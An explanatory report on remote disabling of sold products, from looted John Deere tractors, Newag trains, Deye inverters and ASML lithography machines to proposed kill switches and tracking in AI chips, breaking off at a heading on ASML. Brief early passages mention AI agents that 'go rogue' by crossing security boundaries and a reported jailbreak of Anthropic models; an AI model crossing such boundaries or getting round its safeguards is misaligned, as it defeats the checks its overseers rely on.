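# Remote disabling of sold equipment and services as a precedent for kill switches in AI chips

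## What a kill switch is, and the five ways to stop a product already sold

In disputes over trade, sanctions and war, a kill switch is any means by which someone other than the user can stop a product from working after it has been sold. That could be a dealer, the manufacturer, a cloud company, or a government that can give orders to any of them. The term also has an older meaning, a safety cut-out that the user controls, as on a treadmill or an outboard motor.

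Suppliers have exercised that control several times in recent years. After Russian troops looted John Deere farm machines in Ukraine in 2022, the press reported that the machines had been locked remotely. Western companies also cut Russian customers off from software and cloud services after Russia's invasion that year. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips, the processors built to train and run AI models, and some American lawmakers and researchers want chips that can be located, or even disabled, after delivery. Should buyers of AI chips expect suppliers to disable their chips, as suppliers have done with tractors and cloud accounts?

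That depends in the first place on what "disabled" means. Somebody who locks a tractor sends a signal to a machine in a stranger's yard. Somebody who closes an email account changes a setting on their own computer. The owner of a chip might be exposed to one of these and quite safe from the other. (One recent use of the phrase belongs elsewhere altogether. The Nvidia product that Lacsina (2026) describes in *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* quarantines AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, when they cross security boundaries. Its target is misbehaving software, not a customer's chips.)

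### Five routes

A remote lock is a command that stops an installed device from starting or running. Some car lenders fit cars with equipment for this and use it when a borrower misses payments. The device needs a connection to receive the command and a component that will act on it. The economic analyst Sharma (2026) writes in *'Kill switch'* that a remote lock on a chip would work through software, a licence check or firmware (the low-level code that starts the hardware), without cutting the power. The chip might then fail to boot, block particular workloads or run only in a restricted mode. Sharma adds that chips on general sale usually lack this function, which a manufacturer has to build in deliberately.

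A location lock is a built-in rule that stops a device when someone moves or uses it outside a permitted area. For example, a rental scooter may lose power at the edge of the operator's zone. The operator decides where the scooter will stop when drawing the map, so nobody has to make that decision during the ride. The lock depends on an accurate position reading, so a rider who could feed the scooter a false position could keep riding.

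An expiring licence is a permission limited by time or use. If it is not renewed, the device stops or slows down, so the supplier can stop the product without taking any action. Office software on a yearly subscription often works this way. Once the payments end, the user can still read old documents but not edit them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a version for AI chips called "offline licensing".

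Support withdrawal means ending spare parts, repairs, updates or expert help, so that a product degrades without anyone sending it a command. A phone that no longer gets updates can still make calls, but apps gradually stop running on it. The damage depends on how much support the product needs, and the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML need a great deal.

A service cut-off ends access to something that runs on the supplier's own computers, such as cloud software or a hosted AI model. For example, a webmail provider can close a customer's account. Customers can lose a service this way even if they own all the equipment in their office.

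Telemetry, the data a device reports about its own condition, use or location, is not one of the five routes, although people often talk as if it were. It cannot shut anything down by itself and only supplies data on which some other function acts. Sharma's column explains this correctly, but only after opening with the claim that chipmakers can shut down semiconductors through tracking systems. The distinction has mattered in practice since 30 November 2026, when Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in such chips to run its Fleet Intelligence tool, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool only reads data from the servers and passes it to a cloud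 service that Nvidia runs. Such a tool can show Nvidia that a server is in the wrong country, but somebody would still need one of the five routes to stop the server.

### Four questions for every case

To judge how much to worry, a buyer needs to know the route, who controls the switch, what triggers it, how fast it works, and what the product does when it loses contact with the supplier.

The switch holder is the person or body that can in practice trigger the stop, and it may not be the party named in the contract. A company may have the technical means to stop a product while a government has the legal power to make it do so. The Next Web (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to shut down its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited national security concerns over a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's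 safeguards. Anthropic called the action disproportionate. Good relations with Anthropic would not have protected a customer who had built a product on those models.

The triggers for remote disabling range from theft and missed payments to sanctions and war, and a buyer can control only some of them. An honest customer who pays on time has little to fear from a lock that the supplier uses only against thieves. But a customer may be sanctioned because of its nationality or its shareholders, however well it behaves. The same mechanism can stop thieves and enforce sanctions, so evidence that a supplier locked out thieves proves that the lock exists, but not that the supplier would use it on a paying customer.

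The faster a stop takes effect, the less the user can save. A remote lock or a closed account can take effect within minutes. Withdrawing support may take months or years to have an effect, which gives the user time to find parts elsewhere or train engineers. Some stops give a deadline in advance. Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres abroad that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue, as Engadget reported in *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Such notice is less useful if nobody knows how to act on it. One cloud executive complained that the government had given no guidance on how to apply, even though the 90 days had already begun.

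Losing contact with the supplier protects a device against some of these methods and triggers others. Unplugging the network cable blocks a remote lock, because the command cannot arrive, unless the designer has made the device lock itself after a long period without contact. A device with an expiring licence stops when the licence runs out, because it cannot receive a renewal. A location lock that relies on a satellite receiver inside the device may keep working, while one that exchanges signals with the supplier's servers may not. A machine without support runs until something breaks, and a cloud service becomes unavailable as soon as the connection is lost. A data centre that disconnects from the internet in a crisis is therefore safer from a remote lock but more exposed to an expiring licence.

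### Capability, threat and use

News stories about kill switches often confuse three claims: capability, threat and use. Capability means that there is a working way to stop the product and that somebody could use it. A threat is a statement or rule, made known to the user, about when the switch holder would act. Use means that a product stopped because the switch holder acted. Use proves capability, at least for that product. Capability does not show that anyone intends to act, and a threat may be a bluff.

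The dispute over the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia sold in China, is only about what the chip can do. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia* reports that in 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, a hidden way in. Nvidia denied it, writing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The summons didn't establish that a backdoor exists, and Nvidia has a lot of business at stake in denying it, so neither settles the matter. Customers can't easily check for themselves because, as Sharma notes, manufacturers publish little about such functions.

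A buyer who cannot rule out a kill switch may have to plan as though there were one, which gives the supplier's government some leverage before anyone disables a device.

### AI chips, rented computing power and export controls

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which Nvidia first sold for video games. One chip is of little use for building an advanced model, so developers link many of them in data centres, buildings that supply the chips with power, cooling and fast connections. O'Gara and colleagues gave the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2025. They said the largest data centres then under construction would hold hundreds of thousands of chips and cost billions of dollars.

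Few organisations can pay for that, and many compute buyers, the companies and states that want computing power, never own a chip. They rent time on chips over the internet from a cloud provider. Nvidia designs the chip, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it, a firm such as Dell or Supermicro builds it into a server, a cloud company in Malaysia may own the server, and a laboratory in China may run its models there. Engadget reported that Chinese laboratories have rented Nvidia's most powerful chips through providers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. An owner of chips has to think about locks, licences and support, while a renter faces a service cut-off even if the chips contain no lock, because the cloud provider can end access.

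Export controls are laws that forbid or license the supply of certain goods, software or services to foreign countries or persons. The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and again in October 2023, using performance thresholds to define which chips were covered, and extended the controls to chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration later decided to allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, in return for a 25% payment to the United States, as Roll Call reported in *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By late 2026 Nvidia had also stopped selling the H200 to China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A compute buyer in a country that Washington distrusts therefore has to plan for changes to the rules as well as comply with the current ones.

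These controls work at the point of sale but are much less effective afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that they depend on being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, notice when a middleman diverts it through a third country, and keep banned users from renting equivalent power, none of which the controls themselves make possible. There is strong evidence of smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Los Angeles Times, *'I need to be more careful'*, 2026). In March the Justice Department had charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips there (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The controls do have some effect,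 since by June a server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost about a million dollars on the Chinese grey market, nearly double the American list price (The Next Web).

Lawmakers who want to close the gap mostly cite military rivalry. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to treat AI chips much like foreign arms sales. "It is about the future of military warfare," he said, according to Roll Call. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants a tag on every exported chip to show where it goes, but she stops short of demanding a way to disable the chips.

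O'Gara and colleagues argue that chips are a practical place to enforce rules against the misuse of AI, or to check that rival states are keeping an agreement. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that a handful of companies produce, mostly in countries allied with the United States. They also argue that if the United States could find smuggled chips and deactivate them in forbidden countries, it would have less reason to restrict sales to the third countries through which smugglers work. Honest buyers there would gain access to chips and would accept a switch in return. Ansari rates enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms the paper surveys. One estimate in that paper allows 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, so such controls would mostly apply to future chips.

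As of early December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a chipmaker remotely disabling AI chips that a customer had installed. Sharma knew of no widely documented case in late November, and English-language news coverage has reported none since. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on chip tracking, is close to passing because congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which, as Eastland notes, has passed every year for half a century.

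The known cases differ widely in route, in switch holder and in how firmly anyone has confirmed them.

| Case | Route | Switch holder | Degree of confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looted John Deere farm machines, Ukraine, 2022 | Remote lock | Dealer or manufacturer | Use, according to press reports |
| ASML chipmaking machines in Taiwan | Remote lock | ASML and its customer TSMC | Capability, according to unnamed sources in the press; no known use |
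| ASML chipmaking machines in China | Support withdrawal | ASML, under government orders | Threat: a pending US bill would require permission to service restricted machines (Eastland) |
| Western software and cloud services in Russia, from 2022 | Service cut-off and support withdrawal | Suppliers, partly under sanctions | Use, which many suppliers announced themselves |
| Email of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, 2025 | Service cut-off | Microsoft, after US sanctions | Use, according to press reports; Microsoft denies cutting off the court |
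| Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, 2025 | Service cut-off | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | Use, according to the customer's court case |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, June 2026 | Service cut-off | US government, through Anthropic | Government order, according to The Next Web |
| AI chips abroad that Chinese companies rent | Service cut-off | Data-centre operators, under a US rule | Threat: the rule is in force, and the 90 days end in February 2027 |
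| Nvidia AI chips that customers have installed | Remote lock | Nvidia | Capability suspected by China's regulator and denied by Nvidia; no documented use |

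## Locks on machines: looted John Deere tractors, and locks that work against the owner

The best-known story of a remote lock comes from Melitopol, a city in southern Ukraine that Russian forces had occupied since early March 2022. Over several weeks, Russian troops emptied a dealership there for the American farm machinery maker John Deere. The CNN reporters Fylyppov and Lister, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, put the loss at 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. They wrote that some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, a Russian republic in the Caucasus, where the thieves found them remotely locked.

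Russian troops first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder from the Agrotek dealership, then came back for the rest. CNN's contact in the city said rival groups of soldiers were taking equipment, some in the mornings and others in the evenings. A camera recorded one of the flatbed trucks with a white "Z" on it, the mark of Russian military vehicles in the invasion. Each harvester was worth $300,000. The machines had GPS, so they could be tracked to the Chechen village of Zakhan Yurt. They then seem to have stood idle at a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital. The contact said of the harvesters that the looters "could not even turn them on".

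### How firm the story is

There is better evidence for the theft than for the lock. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) reports that the dealer posted several times on Facebook over two months about stolen Deere harvesters and stolen machines from the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad. CNN relied on a single contact for its account of the lock, and kept the contact anonymous for safety. The contact was probably passing on what somebody else had said or what the machines' telemetry showed, since someone in occupied Melitopol could hardly have watched a soldier try to start a harvester near Grozny.

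Väderstad gave the only on-the-record support, commenting under the dealer's posts that the machines had a remote lock and would not work, DW reported. A manufacturer is well placed to know this, though it also has a reason to tell thieves that their loot is worthless. It isn't clear whether the comment covered the Deere machines as well as Väderstad's own, which are mostly implements that a tractor pulls.

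Later retellings simplified the story. The agricultural news service DTN reported in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (2022) that all 27 machines went to Chechnya, whereas CNN reported that some went only to a nearby village. CNN also wrote that the thieves could use none of the equipment, but the quote from its contact is about the harvesters. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* included a video of tractors and combines on lorries with a police escort. The Ukrainian account that posted the video wrote that the machines came from the Donetsk region, but Melitopol is in the Zaporizhzhia region, so the video appears to show a different theft.

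Nobody has established who sent the command. The Drive, a motoring site, noted at the time that the reports didn't say. The trade magazine Farm Equipment credited the dealership, while Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* credited the manufacturer. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022), in the security magazine CSO, credited "unidentified Ukrainians" in its opening and the dealership further down. DTN asked the major manufacturers about the stolen machines and had received no answer by publication. Deere seems never to have publicly confirmed or denied the lock, and no later report seems to say what happened to the machines.

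Who sent the command matters for the precedent. The machines were stock in a dealer's yard, so they presumably belonged to Agrotek. If Agrotek sent the command, an owner locked its own stolen goods, as people do with stolen phones. If Deere sent it, a manufacturer stopped machines in a foreign country, but on the owner's side. Melitopol is decent evidence that somebody could stop such machines remotely and probably did, though no customer there lost anything to a supplier.

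### How such a lock works, and where it fails

A modern farm machine already has most of the parts a remote lock needs. A satellite receiver works out its position, which farmers use to steer accurately across large fields. A modem sends that position and other telemetry over the mobile network to the manufacturer's computers. Small built-in computers, called controllers, run the engine and other vital functions. To lock the machine, an authorised person marks it as stolen in the supplier's system, which sends a command through the modem, and a controller then prevents the engine from starting.

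Deere had such a network in the region well before the war. John Deere's (2018) Ukrainian-language contract for JDLink, its telemetry service, covers Ukraine, Russia, the European Union, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan. Deere sold the equipment and the service through its dealers, which may be why reporters could not tell dealer and manufacturer apart. A dealer can ask for a lock that the manufacturer's servers carry out.

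DW reported that the stolen machines also had a geofence, a virtual boundary on a map that can either raise an alarm or act as a location lock. DW attributed the stop in Chechnya to remotely activated anti-theft devices, so the geofence probably only helped to track the machines.

A thief can keep a working machine by removing the modem, or by taking the machine out of mobile coverage, before anyone notices the theft. The looters in Melitopol took weeks, which gave the dealer plenty of time to lock the machines. Once a controller has stored the lock command, cutting the connection may no longer help the thief, because the machine can stay locked until it receives a release command.

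A locked machine still has some value to a thief. CNN's contact expected the looters to make some money by selling the harvesters for parts, and had heard that they had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection. Their best hope may have been Ukrainian software. DW noted that some American farmers were already using pirated Ukrainian versions of Deere's programs to get around its repair restrictions.

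In August 2022, at the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas, a researcher who goes by Sick.Codes demonstrated control over displays from Deere tractors, according to Farm Equipment's *6 Things Dealers Need to Know About the Recent John Deere Display* (2022). Deere replied that this had required prolonged physical access and that no customer's equipment had been at risk. The need for physical access is less reassuring for a stolen tractor than for one in a locked barn, because the thief already has that access.

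### Doctorow's objection

The writer and activist Cory Doctorow argued in a post on his blog Pluralistic, *Podcasting "About Those Killswitched Ukrainian Tractors"*, that a kill switch works the same way whoever triggers it. If a command can stop a looted tractor in Chechnya, anyone able to "pressure, hack, or convince" Deere can stop any Deere tractor in the world. He had in mind Russian hackers, ordinary criminals and the US government.

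"Any tractor" is an overstatement, since an old machine without a modem can't receive a command. For connected machines, the argument is sound as a claim about capability, but how likely anyone is to use that capability depends on which of Doctorow's three verbs we consider.

In 2022, people argued about the risk of hacking. John Fulton, a professor of agricultural engineering at Ohio State University, told CSO that attackers could do significant damage only by breaking into one of the big manufacturers, and that even then they would have to go farm by farm. Fulton thus concedes Doctorow's point, which was about breaking into the manufacturer. Whether attackers would have to go farm by farm depends on how the manufacturer's system works. If one operator can send a command to many machines at once, an intruder with that operator's access can too. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises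 agriculture security concerns* mentions a ransomware attack that had halted production at AGCO, another tractor maker, that same month, and rightly calls this very different from stopping tractors in the fields. Doctorow's closest example is a case that Wired reported in 2010, in which a hacker used a dealer's system to disable cars through the remote locks that car lenders use.

When someone reports a machine stolen, whoever controls the lock has to decide whether to believe them. That was easy when soldiers were loading harvesters onto army trucks. It would be harder if heirs disputed an inheritance, or if two companies both claimed a machine after a bankruptcy. Doctorow describes the same problem with car loans. If the borrower insists that the payments are up to date and the dealer disagrees, the dealer can immobilise the car until the borrower pays.

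There is no sign that any government ordered the lock in Melitopol, so the case provides no evidence about government pressure. Doctorow's warning about governments therefore needs support from other cases.

His account of why the switches exist is weaker. He wrote that Deere had built them to thwart American farmers, and he described the repair problem well. A farmer who has mended a tractor may have to wait days and pay hundreds of dollars for a Deere technician to come, inspect the work and type in an unlock code. But this kind of repair lock works differently from a remote lock. It ties a part to a particular machine and rejects a new part until an authorised person enters a code. (CSO's article also confused the two, explaining the Melitopol lock as an example of this parts-pairing.) A repair lock cannot stop a working tractor in Chechnya, though it can make a locked one harder to get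 running again if the thief tries to swap the locked controller. Theft is also reason enough to build a remote lock. DW reported that farm theft happens regularly worldwide and that many manufacturers now have software to disable stolen vehicles.

In a separate dispute over repairs, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere in January 2025, alleging that it had withheld repair capabilities from farmers and independent workshops. Deere rejected the claim in *Deere & Company Responds to Complaint from the U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) and pointed to the self-repair tools it had introduced since 2023.

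### The reply: a lock for the owner

Fulton thought the ability to find and disable stolen equipment was good on the whole, because it gives owners a chance of getting their vehicles back. The hardware site Hackaday had criticised Deere's repair locks for years, but it ran the news under the title *For Once, The Long Arm Of John Deere Presses The Right Button*. Doctorow conceded that locks make stolen goods a little less valuable, but he thought the dangers outweighed this benefit.

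The reply to Doctorow is that an anti-theft lock serves the lawful owner, as long as the owner can ask for the lock, can have it lifted, and knew about it when buying the machine. A lock can also serve the supplier, by steering repairs to its own workshops or protecting its sales territories, or a state, by keeping a product from people the state doesn't want to have it. These locks differ in who decides when the machine stops and who can start it again.

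A commenter on Hackaday's article proposed giving the kill switch to the owner instead of the manufacturer. That would answer most of Doctorow's worry about pressure, because a government would have to pressure each owner separately. But owners would have to keep their own codes safe, and a thief who stole the codes along with the tractor would control the lock. Suppliers have generally not given owners this control, and some have installed locks that did not benefit the owner at all.

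### Newag's trains

The best-documented example involves passenger trains in Poland. In spring 2022 an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), finished overhauling the first of eleven Impuls trains belonging to the Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator in the south-west. The trains were due for this work after a million kilometres. SPS had won the contract with a bid of about $5.5 million, while the trains' manufacturer, Newag, had bid about $750,000 more. SPS reassembled the train following a manual of some 20,000 pages. The on-board computer showed that the train was ready, but no current reached the motors.

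BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) reports that a second train failed in the same way after the same overhaul, and that Newag refused to help. SPS faced contractual penalties of more than $1,000 a day for each idle train. With its six longest trains out of service, the railway had to cut its timetable and put passengers on shorter, crowded trains. Somebody at SPS searched online for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a group known for winning security competitions. Three of its members copied the memory of the on-board computers and compared trains that ran with trains that didn't. They got the first train moving less than an hour before the railway's managers arrived for a planned visit. The railway had been about to cancel SPS's contract and take the trains to Newag.

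Dragon Sector then spent months working out why the trains had stopped. The group examined the software of 29 trains from several Polish operators and found that 24 had functions the official instructions didn't mention. The software contained the map coordinates of several workshops, including one that belongs to PESA, a rival train maker. A train that spent at least ten days at one of these workshops would no longer run. This is a location lock in reverse, because it stops the train in certain places and lets it run everywhere else. Other trains stopped after being fitted with a new component with an unfamiliar serial number, or after travelling a million kilometres.

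One train's software reported a compressor failure on 21 November 2022, although the mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor. The software was programmed to report the failure if the day was 21 or later, the month was November or later and the year was 2021 or later. The programmer probably wanted the train to fail from 21 November 2021 onwards, when it was due for servicing. But the program checked the three numbers separately. On 5 January 2022, for instance, the train ran because the day and the month were too low. All three conditions are met only from the 21st to the end of November and December each year. The train happened to be in the workshop on those days in 2021 and went back into service in January, so the fault first appeared a year late. *Newag admits*, Woźniak's article for the Polish news site OKO.press, confirms that the train locks itself on 21 November and 21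 December and unlocks itself on the first of the following month.

None of these triggers needed an outside command. The researchers did find a device on one train that received the lock's status from the on-board computer and was connected to a mobile modem. They presumed it allowed remote communication with the train, and removing it didn't stop anything from working. They didn't report any remote command to stop a train.

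Dragon Sector and Newag's technicians could undo the locks, but the trains' owner could not. Dragon Sector discovered a sequence of button presses in the driver's cab that released the lock on replaced components. No manual mentioned the sequence, and a software update removed it after news of the first restart. Newag's technicians could also revive locked trains. When Woźniak asked how, the company's spokesman replied only that they had restored the integrity of the systems through "diagnostics, verification, and validation". Dragon Sector built its own tool, which changed stored settings but not the program itself. A changed program would have needed new safety certification before the train could carry passengers, so the group did not fix the train with the date in its software.

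### Who put the locks there?

Newag denies that it did. Railway Technology reported that Newag's president, Zbigniew Konieczek, suggested that competitors might have interfered with the software. The company also asked the rail regulator to consider taking the affected trains out of service. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* described this as an apparent threat against the people who had got the trains running again. In April 2024 Newag's spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contained no locking function, and also passed on a "theory" that the hackers had caused the trouble.

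Newag's own lawsuit contradicts that theory. The company sued SPS and the Dragon Sector members for copyright infringement because they had copied and decompiled its software (turned the machine code back into readable code) without a licence. EU law sometimes allows this. In Top System (C-13/20), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, and may disable a function that keeps it from working properly. To avoid that ruling, Newag argued that the hackers had corrected no errors and had installed no modified software. If that is true, they cannot have put the locks there.

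It is also hard to believe that a competitor did it. The coordinates cover the workshops of Newag's competitors, so a competitor that planted them would have been sabotaging its own business. Woźniak adds that the displays in the driver's cab, which run on a separate computer, apparently showed a copyright warning when a train moved after standing still for more than 21 days, which was also one of the conditions for locking. Newag had mentioned these warnings in its own publications, but when asked what triggered them, it replied that it was not their author. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, judged Dragon Sector's conclusions trustworthy. A manager at Koleje Mazowieckie, the railway around Warsaw, told a parliamentary meeting that his company ran 23 types of vehicle and had seen this problem only with the Impuls trains.

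Newag has since commissioned an audit of the Impuls software from an expert at a scientific institution. According to the company, the expert did not find the mechanisms that the hackers had described. wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki* carries Newag's statement that this refutes the hackers' claims. The audit would refute them only if the expert had examined the software that was on the trains in 2022. Trains received at least one update afterwards, and source code held at the factory cannot establish what a train was running at the time. The evidence that the locks existed is strong, and Newag has not convincingly explained how they got there. No court is known to have ruled on who put them there.

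Newag's first suit reached a Warsaw court on 28 August 2024, and *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) reported that by March 2026 Newag was demanding more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw and more than 5.1 million in a second suit in Gdańsk, where it alleges damage to its reputation. The two claims total about €2.7 million. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry into Newag's market practices. Do Rzeczy's *Polska firma chce odebrania immunitetu poseł Matysiak* reported that a criminal investigation continues and that the company stresses that none of its employees is formally accused.

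Newag also sued Paulina Matysiak, a member of parliament who had raised the matter in committee. A court in Tarnów rejected the civil suit because she has parliamentary immunity, according to wPolityce's *Chcą odebrać immunitet Matysiak!*. The company then asked parliament to lift her immunity. In May 2026 the responsible committee cancelled the session at which it was to consider the request.

The railways had bought these trains with public money, owned them outright and were having them serviced as the rules required. Fulton's defence of anti-theft locks doesn't apply here, since nobody had stolen the trains. The railways also had no warning, and if a buyer had asked Newag about locks, it would have said there were none. To find the locks, outsiders had to read the memory of an undocumented computer, and they have been in court ever since.

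### Deye's solar inverters

In mid-November 2024, solar inverters sold under the brand of the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States. An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that household appliances use. The inverters displayed a message that their use was not allowed in the United States and that the owner should contact the supplier. Deye had an agreement with an American company, Sol-Ark, which sold Deye-made inverters in the United States under its own brand, but the owners of the inverters that stopped had bought them through other sellers.

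Reuters, which reported on the incident in May 2025, could not determine how many inverters were involved. It is also unclear how they were disabled. Reuters' sources said it was done from China, which would mean a remote lock, while Deye described an automatic authorisation check in the product, which would be closer to a location lock. The difference mattered little to the household, because in both cases getting the inverter working again depended on a supplier that had not wanted it in the country.

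These owners had stolen nothing, and many of them may not have known that Deye and Sol-Ark had divided up the market. The lock protected a sales arrangement they had no part in. The Deye case is therefore a closer parallel than Melitopol for anyone who buys sensitive equipment from a reseller, because the buyer pays full price for a product that the manufacturer considers to be in the wrong place.

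### Machine tools that notice when someone moves them

Location locks are useful to governments too. The most accurate machine tools, which cut metal into precise shapes, can make parts for missiles or for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Japan, like other exporting countries, therefore requires a licence to export such machines, and the authorities want to know who will use the machine and where, even after the sale.

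Japanese manufacturers such as DMG Mori fit relocation detectors for this reason. If somebody moves the machine, the controller will not run. Only the manufacturer is supposed to be able to release the lock, after checking where the machine is and who has it. Even an honest factory has to ask the manufacturer before moving a machine to another hall.

It is hard to say how well the detectors work. There appears to be no public count of the diversions they have stopped, and a full count is impossible because a smuggler who chooses a different machine leaves no trace. Japanese machine tools have turned up in Russia's arms industry despite the controls. This shows that the controls don't stop every machine, but it is weaker evidence against the detectors, because some of those machines may never have had one and others may have gone straight to a buyer who had lied about the purpose. A detector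 cannot catch a factory that starts making missile parts with a machine it hasn't moved.

The lock on a machine tool serves the state and does not directly benefit the owner. Unlike the locks on the Polish trains, it is one the manufacturer can tell the buyer about before the sale, so the buyer can weigh the restriction against the price or buy elsewhere. Supporters of location checks on AI chips want something similar, though a chip is far easier to carry off than a machine that weighs several tonnes.

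## Dependence on maintenance: ASML's chipmaking machines

A Japanese machine tool that has locked after a move needs one visit from its manufacturer to restart, but the machines that print the most advanced chips need regular visits even if they are never moved. Only ASML, based in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, makes these chipmaking machines. Its biggest customer for them is TSMC, which makes Nvidia's AI chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could also shut the machines down remotely if China invaded Taiwan. The headlines were about the remote shut-off, but the evidence that the machines depend on maintenance is much stronger.

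### What an EUV machine does, and why it needs so much upkeep

A lithography machine uses light to print the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. According to Fedasiuk and Torres in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin every second, and the tin gives off the light. Nearly every material absorbs light of this wavelength, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with very precise mirrors instead of lenses. One machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs between $150 million and $400 million.

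As an EUV machine runs, some of the tin also settles on the mirror that collects the light, and the mirror reflects less until engineers clean or replace it. Other parts slowly drift out of position. The tolerances are often smaller than an atom, as War on the Rocks explains, and small deviations in alignment, temperature or vibration reduce the yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer. A neglected machine may therefore keep running for a while but produce more and more scrap.

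Much of the maintenance takes place inside the customer's factory, in clean rooms where engineers have to wear special suits. ASML offers some customers, including TSMC, joint service contracts under which the customer's own staff do part of the routine maintenance and have access to the machine's system.

### What Bloomberg's sources said

Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Taipei Times, cited anonymous sources who said that ASML and TSMC both had ways to disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan. Two of them said that American officials had privately raised the danger of an attack with Dutch and Taiwanese officials. Two others said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials, when they met about the threat, that it could disable the machines remotely. The Dutch government had also run simulations of an invasion.

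The sources gave few details about the method, but said that ASML can force a remote shut-off as part of its regular servicing and updates. They also said that the machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

The forced shut-off is a remote lock. The separate claim, that the machines would run out of spare parts, describes support withdrawal, which would stop them even if ASML had no way to send them commands.

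The only evidence for the remote lock is the account of the unnamed sources. If they are right, ASML told its own government that it could lock the machines remotely, which is more than a rumour. But ASML had a reason to be reassuring, because governments decide where it may sell its machines, and nobody has reported a test of the lock. The dependence on maintenance is better supported. ASML would not discuss a kill switch with The Register, but it confirmed that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance.

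As with the looted tractors, later accounts exaggerated the story. Data Center Dynamics reported that ASML had "installed a kill switch" in a machine it had sold to TSMC, and that ASML, rather than the Dutch government, had run the simulations. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) said it was uncertain whether ASML had this power at all, but guessed that a kill switch might be hidden among the millions of lines of code in its machines. Bloomberg's sources had described a more ordinary capability, since a company that can log in to a machine to update its software can often stop the machine too, whether or not anyone designed a switch for that purpose.

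Neither ASML nor TSMC seems to have publicly confirmed or denied the shut-off since.

### A lock that the customer may want

The shut-off in Taiwan resembles the tractors in Melitopol more than the Polish trains, because the customer appears to be on the same side as the supplier. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in an interview that Bloomberg dated to September 2023 that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that a military invasion would make its factory "non-operable". Liu had made the same argument on CNN in the summer of 2022, explaining that such a factory depends on a constant connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. He was describing the withdrawal of support and didn't mention a switch.

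A remote lock could easily fail in an invasion. The attacker might first cut Taiwan's undersea cables or power supply, which would stop a command from Veldhoven from reaching the machines. TSMC has its own access to them, so its engineers could disable them on site if they were willing and had time. Somebody would also have to decide that an invasion had begun, which is easy once troops have landed but much harder during a blockade or a large military exercise. Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to TNW, so a shut-off on a false alarm would be extremely expensive.

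Withdrawing support avoids these problems because nobody needs to send a command. A war would keep ASML's engineers and spare parts away. But the machines would take longer to stop working than if they were disabled remotely, and the occupiers could use them in the meantime.

### What ASML can see from a distance

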